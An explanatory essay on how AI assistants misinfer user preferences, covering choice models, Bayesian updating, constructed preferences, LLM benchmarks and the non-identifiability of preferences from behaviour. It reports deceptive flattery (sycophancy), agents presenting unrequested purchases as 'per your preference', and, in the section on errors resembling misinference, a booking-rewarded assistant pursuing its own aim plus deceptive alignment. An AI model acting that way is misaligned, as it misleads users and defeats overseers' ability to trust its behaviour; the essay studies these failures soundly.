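# Preference misinference in AI decision support: how it happens, how its failure modes are listed, and which tests detect it

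## How an AI system infers what a user wants

An AI system that advises people or acts for them has to work out what they want, usually from indirect evidence such as purchases, messages, photographs and earlier conversations. Preference misinference occurs when the system attributes to a user a preference they do not have, or do not have in the current situation, and then advises or acts on it. Decision support covers the systems that can make this error, including those that recommend options, filter the information that goes into a decision or decide on the user's behalf.

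In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. In the announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) warned that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user doesn't love golf but goes there out of love for their son.

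Every photograph in this story is genuine, and the user repeatedly chose to go to the golf course. A golf weekend suggested on that basis would look well founded, probably more so than most advice from friends.

### Five steps from photographs to advice

The AI system collects evidence, attributes it to a person, interprets it, applies the result to a new decision, and recommends something. An error can occur at any of these five steps.

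The collecting step already leaves out some of the user's data. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the technical companion to the announcement, Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and a user's mail and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore built an engine that searches the user's data for pieces relevant to the request and puts them in the model's working memory. If a search for weekend plans finds the golf photos but misses a message complaining about another cold morning beside the ninth green, the remaining steps start from a lopsided sample.

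Attribution means deciding whose preference the evidence reflects. In Venkatachary's example, a model sees a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and might conclude that the user enjoys heavy metal, although the user bought them as a birthday present for a brother. Shared household accounts can lead to the same mistake. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a variant in which agents attributed an assistant's idea to the user. The assistant had suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user never took up the suggestion. All four agents in the test still followed it when they had to buy another audiobook, and one explained the purchase as "per your preference". In the golf case, the visits are the user's, but the enthusiasm in the pictures is arguably the son's.

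The golf inference goes wrong mainly at the interpretation step. The assistant can infer what a person prefers from their repeated visits to a golf course only by assuming something about why people go to places.

Carrying over means applying the result to a decision that the evidence was not about. A liking can be real and still be irrelevant to that decision. Venkatachary describes a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. This is usually called over-personalisation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), on assistants that act unprompted, treats it as one of two linked problems, identifying which of a user's preferences are active in the present situation and interpreting them correctly. For the golf user, the question at this step is whether Saturdays at the course are evidence about a holiday without the son.

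In the last step, the assistant decides how to act on the inferred preference. It can mention a golf hotel, ask whether the user is interested in golf, book the hotel, or say nothing. If the inference is false, the user can correct a mention or a question in one sentence ("I don't like golf", in Woodward's version), but a booking could leave them paying for a non-refundable weekend stay.

### Preferences, choice sets and choice models

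A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that this ranking may stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement, and that it leaves out the person's reasons. People also construct some rankings only when a choice comes up. Values are the broader priorities behind the rankings. The golf user prefers a Saturday at the course to a Saturday at home because they value time with their son. If the son gives up golf for swimming, the user will still value that time but no longer prefer the golf course. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore doubt that a system which models rankings without reasons will extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse.

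The choice set consists of the options that the person knew of and could have chosen. An observer can sometimes see it, as when an experimenter offers someone two options, but more often has to guess. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), a paper on how robots can learn what people want, gives the example of someone switching a robot off. The act is informative only because the person could have left the robot on, and the robot has to know that. The paper also warns that a wrong guess about the choice set can spoil the inference. If an assistant assumes that the golf user chose freely among golf, tennis and the cinema, it will infer considerable enthusiasm for golf from each visit, when the real choice may have been between driving the son to his lesson and leaving him without a lift.

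A choice model is the set of assumptions by which a system gets from what a person did or said to what the person prefers. The most common one in machine learning is the Boltzmann model, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes as the standard for learning from human feedback:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × utility of the option)

Utility is a number for how good the option is by the person's own standards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The actual probability is the expression divided by its sum over every option in the choice set, so a wrong choice set distorts the result even when the utilities are right.

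The parameter β expresses how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person chooses better options more often, and at infinity they always take the best one. Suppose a Saturday at the course has utility 1 for the person and a Saturday at home has utility 0. With β at 0, the person goes to the course half the time, with β at 1 about 73% of the time, and with β at 3 about 95%. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for an option within some margin of the best, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

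β also determines how much the system infers from a single choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that a system that assumes a higher β concentrates its probability on fewer candidate preferences. If the person has chosen badly, the likelihood of their true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Bayesian updating combines such a model with a series of observations. The system starts from a prior, which gives a probability to each set of preferences the user might have. After each choice, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood, which is the chance, according to the choice model, that a person with those preferences would have chosen that way. It then rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next choice.

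In the golf example, again with invented numbers, the assistant quickly becomes confident in a wrong answer. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that the user loves golf (utility 1 for going, 0 for staying at home) or is indifferent to it (0 for both), and starts with a 20% probability that the user loves golf. Ten Saturdays at the course raise that probability to about 92% if β is 1, and to more than 99% if β is 3. Both figures follow correctly from Bayes' rule, but the user does not love golf, and the true explanation was not among the possibilities considered. That explanation is that the user is indifferent to golf and gets utility 1 from being wherever the son plays. If it is added, it fits the ten Saturdays exactly as well as love of golf does, so the visits do not change the odds between the two.

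Errors remain even when the list is complete and the choice model is correct. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a small simulated flight-booking task in which exact Bayesian updating is possible. Each of the 624 simulated users has fixed preferences over departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. The exact Bayesian assistant picked the user's favourite among new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The remaining errors, about one recommendation in five, were due only to the small amount of evidence.

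### What changes with a language model

In the flight-booking world, anyone can inspect the Bayesian assistant's prior, choice model and current probabilities. An assistant built on a large language model also bases its advice on some relation between what people do and what they want. But this choice model is implicit in billions of numerical weights set during training, so nobody can read it directly.

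Researchers can infer a language model's assumptions about users from its behaviour. Qiu and colleagues tested ordinary language models on the same flights. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% after the first round to 51% after the fifth, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, where guessing gives 33%. Human participants, tested on a subset of the users, went from 39% to 47%. These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that without special training such models often fall back on simple rules, for instance that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models' designers did not specify this assumption about travellers.

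Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, instead asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take, and compared the predictions with thousands of real choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule "take the gamble with the higher average payoff", while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. The model behaved as though it had set β too high, which the researchers could detect only because they had human choices to compare with its predictions.

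*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) revisits the flight task using linear probes, which are simple statistical models that try to recover a quantity from a network's internal activity. In a version of Gemma 2 trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant, the probes recovered a fair approximation of the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes. They found no such approximation in the same model before that training. A third version, trained on the users' true choices, held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations, so its advice did not fully reflect what it had inferred. These results come from small open models and a task with four features per flight, so the method may not carry over to an assistant with access to ten years of someone's mail.

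The simplest way to find out what an assistant has inferred about a user is to ask it, and the answer may be useful. *From Weights to Words* (2026) finds that language models, when prompted to explain an observed choice in text, reliably give reasonable explanations that suit the domain. But an explanation can be reasonable without describing what produced the advice. For example, "you love golf" is a reasonable explanation of several hundred golf photographs, whether or not the assistant based its advice on that inference.

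### Errors that resemble misinference

An AI system misinfers a preference when it attributes to a user a preference that is false, or false for the occasion. In the user study *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 22 inferences were inaccurate and made participants uncomfortable. One participant wanted to be able to tell the system it was wrong, since "I only asked you one time". Another 15 inferences were accurate, but participants did not want the system to bring them up. Those 15 raise a question of privacy and are not misinferences.

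Four other faults can lead to equally bad advice even when the system has inferred the user's preferences correctly, or at least when its inference is not the cause.

A factual error is a mistake about the user's options. Venkatachary mentions that Gemini may treat the application deadline for a graduate programme as past when it is still to come. Advice to give up on the application would then be bad, but the assistant may still have correctly inferred whether the user wants to apply, in which case correcting the date would fix the advice.

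*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. In one of its cases, reported by The Decoder, someone asks whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and expressed regret about the lack of bins. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) limits the term to affirmation that comes at the cost of independent judgement or appropriate correction, which excludes warmth and genuine agreement. An assistant that accepts a user's statement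 "I don't like golf" is therefore not being sycophantic, since users are the authority on their own tastes.

The two failures are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If the person with the trash wanted approval, the model inferred that correctly but should not have given it. If they wanted an honest answer, the flattering reply also rests on a mistaken inference about what they wanted. A single transcript is often not enough to tell which case it was.

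Persuasion changes the preference itself. Suppose the assistant keeps suggesting golf lessons until the bored parent signs up and comes to enjoy them. The inference was false in January but true by June, so asking the user in June whether they like golf will reveal no error. Influence of this general kind can happen quickly. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

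Finally, a system may pursue an aim of its own. A travel assistant could correctly infer what the golf user wants and still recommend the golf hotel, because its training rewarded bookings and that hotel is easy to book. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers usually describe two much-discussed worries as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries an unintended goal from training into new situations, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training while holding a different aim. The user cannot tell from the recommendation alone which fault produced it. Telling the assistant "I don't like golf" is a reasonable first test, because new information should correct a false inference but not change the system's aim. However, Venkatachary admits that Gemini sometimes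 misses a correction, so a second golf hotel a week later would not prove that the assistant had a different aim.

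## When the user has no settled preference to infer

A man buys cigarettes most days and says he wants to quit. An assistant that does his weekly shopping must decide whether to buy a carton. Whether it infers his preference correctly depends on what counts as his preference, which could be at least three things: what he chooses, what he says, or what he would endorse if he were well informed.

### Three standards for one smoker

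By the choice standard, the man prefers smoking, since he chooses it nearly every day. This standard is easy to apply because purchases cost money and leave records, but it cannot count a purchase as a mistake. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but only by assuming a utility that choices reflect imperfectly, and that assumption goes beyond the choices themselves.

If we judge a smoker's preference by what he says, and he says he wants to quit, then he prefers to quit. This standard respects his authority over his own wants, and under it a cigarette purchase can count as a lapse. But saying he wants to quit commits him to little, and he may tell his doctor one thing and a colleague on a smoking break another.

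Under the informed-endorsement standard, a smoker's preference is what he would want if he understood the health risks, the withdrawal symptoms and his chances of quitting, and had thought it over calmly. Both his purchases and his statements can therefore misrepresent it. Nobody can observe this preference, so someone has to decide which information counts and how calm he must be. A designer who dislikes smoking will probably conclude that well-informed smokers want to quit. Some would rather continue; a man of 85, for example, might know all the risks and still endorse his smoking.

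These verdicts need not contradict each other. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people hold preferences in layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and commitments about who they are, to abstract values. The smoker can want a cigarette now and also want to be a non-smoker. Kanwal and Tran add that health policy treats preferences for smoking as products of misinformation, addiction and exposure, and so as legitimate targets of intervention. An assistant that leaves out the carton on those grounds is closer to treating the smoker than to inferring what the smoker wants.

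An accuracy figure for preference inference therefore means little unless readers know which standard the evaluators used. For example, given the same evidence, "He prefers cigarettes" is correct by the choice standard but a misinference by the statement standard.

### Answers that depend on the question

All three standards assume that the smoker has some ranking for the assistant to get right. Suppose the assistant has to infer whether he prefers nicotine patches or gum, and he has never thought about either. If someone asks him, he will probably still answer.

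The political scientist Philip Converse described this possibility in 1964, using surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews on whether the government should leave matters such as electric power and housing to private business. Answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have agreed less if people had been changing their minds gradually. Converse concluded that a small group held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. One objection is that people with firm views might also give unstable answers to a vague question.

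*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports a pattern that random error cannot explain. In the first of its three experiments, 173 male undergraduates chose between two imaginary bets in each of 12 pairs. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

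Anyone who prefers a safe bet to a long shot should ask a higher price for the safe bet. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed in detail, the students chose the safe bet about half the time but usually put the higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

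Lichtenstein and Slovic then checked whether unreliable answers could produce these results. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and misreports that preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The frequencies in the first experiment then require p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, but that product cannot exceed 0.25. It comes closest at p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the responses.

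In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They saw everything three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave the final ones. Six still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so in some. The experimenter then tried to persuade these 11 to change their answers, if necessary by showing them how those answers could cost them money. He could sell a student the long shot at the student's own price, swap it for the safe bet that the student preferred, and buy that back at the student's lower price. The student would end up with no bet and less money, and the cycle could start again. Nine students eventually changed at least one answer. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they really felt.

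Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the probabilities.

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are like the third umpire's pitches only when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. His argument gives no reason to doubt that someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years prefers it to coffee.

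The reversals were hard to eliminate. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported them among casino patrons in Las Vegas. For one typical pair, according to Slovic, 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a study around 13 theories that might explain the effect away, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found it. It disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Those penalties may have revealed an existing preference or trained people to form one, but few people get that kind of practice before choosing a surgical treatment.

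The kind of data an AI system learns from can therefore determine which preference it infers. A system that learns from choices between pairs of bets would infer that many of these students prefer the safe bet, while one that learns from their selling prices would infer the reverse. More data of the same kind would only make each system more confident. Slovic warns against assuming that choices show the true preference and that only prices are biased.

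A preference is indeterminate when nothing the person has said, done or decided settles the comparison. For example, a smoker who has never compared nicotine patches with gum has an indeterminate preference between them. If he is asked which he prefers and answers at random, his answer is a non-attitude. If he works out a view on the spot, it is a constructed preference, which a different wording of the question might have reversed. If he had already decided on gum but told nobody, his preference would be determinate but unknown to the assistant.

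### Language models that fill the gap

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a question about someone's preferences can't be answered from the information given. It compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. All four are older than the best current models, so the exact rates it reports may no longer hold.

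The models received a ranking of items and answered questions about it. A question is determined if its answer follows from the ranking and undetermined if it does not. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and tiramisu. The ranking determines that they prefer pizza with burgers to sushi with tiramisu, because they prefer pizza to sushi and burgers to tiramisu. The choice between pizza with tiramisu and sushi with burgers is undetermined, because the ranking doesn't show whether getting the pizza makes up for getting the tiramisu.

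Given complete rankings of 50 items, all four models got every comparison of bundles right when the ranking determined the answer. When it did not, GPT-5.2 recognised that it could not decide in 17% of cases, and the other three never did. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of answers followed a lexicographic rule, which compares the best item in each bundle and looks at the next best only to break a tie. In the example, the rule picks the bundle with the pizza. All four models always picked a single well-liked item over a bundle of less-liked ones, even when the bundle held more than 20.

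Depending on the model, 70% to 100% of the responses applied the rule without comment, and at most 17% flagged it as an assumption. A user would therefore see a definite answer with no sign that the model had supplied part of the preference.

Hosseini and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. They rewrote the rankings as plain descriptions of what a person likes to eat and tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B on 60 undetermined comparisons. GPT-5.2 identified none of them as undetermined and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%, although both answered every matched determined question correctly. Both did better when a question concerned a dish missing from the list, which they flagged between a third and a half of the time. Letting models write code did not help with the bundles. The models wrote the assumption into their programs, and every answer to an undetermined comparison was wrong.

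Hosseini and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version that included the option "there is not enough information to decide", because "Which bundle does the person prefer?" presupposes an answer, and a model that guesses might only be cooperating. The clearest results come from a different task. The models saw 150 statements of the form "this item is preferred to that one", covering 100 items, and had to compare two of the items. The question is determined if a chain of statements connects the two. The table gives the share of correct answers, using chains of length nine for the determined questions.

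| Model | Undetermined, open question | Undetermined, option offered | Determined, open question | Determined, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Offering the option let every model catch every undetermined pair. Gemini did so with no loss of accuracy on questions that had an answer, but Claude began to call some of those undetermined too, and its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B had seemed excellent at spotting undetermined pairs even without the option, but their results on determined questions show that they tended to stop searching early and declare the items incomparable, which is correct whenever no chain exists. A system that always declared items incomparable would therefore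 get full marks on a test made up only of undetermined questions.

The false alarms may be confined to hard searches, the only kind of preference question on which Hosseini and colleagues saw them. With complete rankings, the option to answer "uncertain" made little difference to most questions that had a determined answer. Models also do not always choose "uncertain" when it is correct. In a task about ties where it was the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time and Gemini never did.

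These rankings were random and did not come from real people. "Undetermined" here means that the answer does not follow from the information supplied, either because the person has no view about the bundles or because the list leaves their view out. An assistant should not invent a preference in either case, but its next step should differ. Asking can recover a view the person already holds, while someone without a view may need help forming one before their answer means much.

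### Helping a shopper form a preference

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes CoPref, a model of users who have no settled preferences. It sorts a product's features by what a user needs before they can form a preference about them. For search features, such as price, the assistant only has to ask. For experience features, people know what they like only when they see it, so the assistant has to show examples. For credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, the assistant has to give an explanation. Which group a feature belongs to can depend on what the user already knows.

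To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They later stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and in 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. This is encouraging, but the study counted any non-empty written answer as a preference, and participants could have written one without having a settled preference, as Converse's respondents did.

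Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, around simulated shoppers who follow the CoPref model. It has 100 shoppers each for clothes, films and books, all based on real customers' records. An assistant talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target, which is the last item the real customer bought or rated highly.

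Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to develop them in conversation. The highest score by any of the five models on any kind of product was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% across the three kinds of product when questions alone could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations, so much of the difficulty comes from what the shopper does not yet know.

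In the transcripts, all five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to ask the shopper to confirm something they had already made clear. Giving two of the models the shopper's past ratings did not significantly improve their performance, but replacing GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions of its examples with full catalogue descriptions raised its average success rate from 36% to 46%.

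CoShop does not go as far as Slovic, however, because each simulated shopper has a hidden target whose features define the "right" preferences. An assistant can help the shopper discover an existing preference for wool, but it cannot make the shopper prefer cotton by showing cotton first. The benchmark thus applies a version of the choice standard, and it can show that an assistant failed to bring out a preference but not that it created one. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification, that preferences in their model never change once the shopper has formed them.

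### Whether there can be an error without a fact

If a user has no preference until someone asks about it, an assistant may seem unable to infer that preference incorrectly, because there is no preference yet for the inference to differ from.

Telling a smoker "you prefer patches to gum" implies that he has a ranking. If he has none, the statement is false, just as it would be false to give any middle name for a man who doesn't have one. The assistant may still recommend patches because they are cheaper, which implies nothing about his preference. Its error is to give his preference as the reason, and this can do harm. Hosseini and colleagues warn that agents built on such models may take actions that a user never authorised while presenting them as the user's preferences. A smoker who reads that the assistant chose patches "based on your preferences" also has less reason to think the matter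 over himself.

The best answer to this reply is that the smoker does have a ranking. A preference can be simply a disposition to choose, which is one of the readings that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list. If he is offered patches and gum, he will take one, and which one is a fact about him that an assistant can try to predict. The lexicographic rule may even predict it fairly well. Slovic describes experiments in which people choosing between two options favoured the one that was better on the most important attribute. In one experiment, 67% chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. On this view, the language models made a reasonable forecast, and the answer "cannot decide" is not much use to someone who wants an assistant to order dinner.

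This argument works for forecasts but is less convincing for statements about what someone prefers. In the same road-safety experiment, other groups saw the two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People are therefore disposed to favour one programme when they choose and the other when they match values, and the experiment doesn't show which disposition is the preference. Someone could test the claim "You would probably take the patches if you saw both", but "You prefer patches" leaves out the condition that the user sees both options.

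An assistant also often controls that condition, because it decides whether the user sees one option or two and whether the price comes first. As Kanwal and Tran put it, elicitation is itself an intervention, so the assistant can help make its own forecast come true. The choice standard requires only a disposition to choose. If that is enough to establish a preference between patches and gum, it is hard to deny that the man who says he wants to quit, but is disposed to choose the carton, prefers it.

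## Why choices alone cannot reveal preferences

Suppose an assistant could predict, without error and in every situation, when the smoker will light a cigarette. Those predictions would still not establish whether he wants to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this argument about anyone who might be irrational. They assume the observer already knows everything about the person's behaviour, so seeing more choices would not remove the difficulty.

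### One behaviour, many explanations

The argument starts from the premise that behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, and that the observer sees neither. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it, much like the utilities in the Boltzmann model. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's habits, mistakes and biases. Together they produce the policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation:

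p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to infer the reward R from it. Any planner and reward that together produce π fit the evidence, and there are always many such pairs, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

Suppose the smoker faces only two situations. He smokes after breakfast, and he does not smoke in his daughter's car. Here are four explanations, each listing the reward for smoking first and the reward for abstaining second.

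| Explanation | After breakfast | In the car | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards |
| Lapsing | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher reward unless a craving wins, as it does after breakfast |

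All four accounts of the smoker predict the same behaviour, so watching him smoke can't favour one over another. But what an assistant should buy when it does his shopping depends on which account is true. It should buy cigarettes if he is rational and leave them out if he is lapsing. If he is indifferent, either choice is fine. If he is anti-rational, he would like a cigarette in the car and none after breakfast. That sounds absurd, although the man himself says he doesn't want the one after breakfast.

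Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations for any behaviour. In the rational explanation, whatever the person does has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. The anti-rational explanation reverses the signs of both the rewards and the planner. In the indifferent explanation, all rewards are zero and the planner produces the behaviour without using them. Because this planner ignores rewards, it fits the behaviour equally well with any other reward function, so behaviour alone cannot narrow down what the person wants.

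Bayesian updating does not avoid the problem. To calculate how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, a system has to average over the planners the person might have. This requires a prior probability for each planner, which the behaviour cannot supply.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The anti-rational smoker looks contrived, so one might expect this rule to eliminate him.

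Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a complete description of something. If a planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour, a short program can recover the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few extra lines of program can also turn a description of the behaviour into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation, so these three are always close to the simplest explanation possible.

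We cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Changing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same and makes the explanation no more complex, because a program that looks for the lowest number in a list is no longer than one that looks for the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is more complex than the three artificial ones because it has to include many facts about the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A true explanation of those people's choices would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rational explanation can leave these facts out because it contains no biases.

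They call this step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. The laws of physics are long, for example, but much shorter than a list of everything that has ever happened. If human preferences and biases are like that, the shortest description of the behaviour already includes the true explanation, and the artificial ones only add a few lines to it. Occam's razor would then favour the true explanation by a small margin. This objection does not apply to the reversed explanation, because its low complexity does not depend on the conjecture.

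The measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little space. Other ways of measuring simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent explanation close to the simplest. Limiting only the reward function's complexity also favours the indifferent explanation, because its rewards are all zero.

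### What a wrong explanation can cost

Regret is how much less a person gets from the assistant's policy than they would from the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Suppose a smoker values a carton of cigarettes at 1 and no carton at −1, or the reverse, and the assistant doesn't know which. Whether it buys the carton or not, it risks the maximum regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases. That is half the maximum, so by the theorem no strategy can guarantee less.

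This is a worst case, and the theorem gives no probability for it. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe a less extreme case. They simulated 150 users of a video service, each with five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. One recommender had data on all ten traits, so it could predict how each user would behave, and it chose the videos that the user was most likely to finish. Users finished about 77% of them, but the average value to the user was about −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something else. When a recommender chose the videos that best matched users' preferences, users finished only about 46%, but the average value was about +3.

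An assistant that treated finishing a video as proof of liking it would make the same choices as the recommender with the 77% completion rate. Gorman and Armstrong invented the formulas behind these figures, so the exact values mean little, but the example shows that an assistant can predict behaviour perfectly and still give advice that leaves people worse off.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

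Some ambiguity about utilities is harmless. If the smoker's utilities are 1 for patches and 0 for gum, an assistant that infers 10 and 5 ranks them the same way and will give the same advice. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option is best.

More evidence resolves other ambiguities. Someone who takes the bus every day may dislike driving or may have no car, and an observer could find out which by seeing what they do when they have a car. If people always chose optimally, watching them in enough different situations would settle such questions.

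Reversing a utility is harmful, because it turns the best option into the worst, and more choices do not help to detect it. The Boltzmann model makes this easy to see. Its probabilities depend only on β multiplied by utility, and that product stays the same if both change sign:

(−β) × (−utility) = β × utility

If smoking has utility 1, abstaining has utility 0, and β is 1, the person smokes about 73% of the time. Setting β to 2 and halving the utilities also gives 73%, which is harmless because the ranking is the same. Setting β to −1 and the utility of smoking to −1 gives 73% again, but this person would rather not smoke and tends to pick the worse option. Researchers exclude this possibility by requiring that β is not negative, a sensible assumption that no record of choices could confirm.

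A preference ranking is identifiable if enough evidence of the available kind could single it out. The rankings in Qiu and colleagues' flight-booking task were identifiable because the exact Bayesian assistant knew how the simulated travellers chose. The smoker's ranking is not identifiable without an assumption about how he chooses, even with another ten years of receipts.

### What the objections have to assume

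One objection is that people usually infer what others want well enough to share a house or run a shop. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to people too, who must therefore be relying on shared beliefs about what humans tend to want and which behaviour counts as a mistake. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Everyday inference therefore starts with more than behaviour and a preference for simplicity, and it depends on the shared beliefs being true of the person in question.

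Observers can agree about a person's preferences and still be wrong, and they do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

A thought experiment in *Normative assumptions*, a blog post on the same problem, shows what these beliefs contribute. If a shopper offers less for a product after hearing a low random number, nearly everyone calls that a bias. If the shopper offers less because the seller was insulting, it is harder to say whether that is a bias. If the public is also watching, offering less to an insulting seller seems perfectly rational. The shopper does the same thing in each case, but the observer's opinion about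 what a person can reasonably care about differs. A reader commented that even losing money in a cycle of trades could be rational for someone who enjoyed trading, so Lichtenstein and Slovic's experimenter had to assume that his students did not enjoy it.

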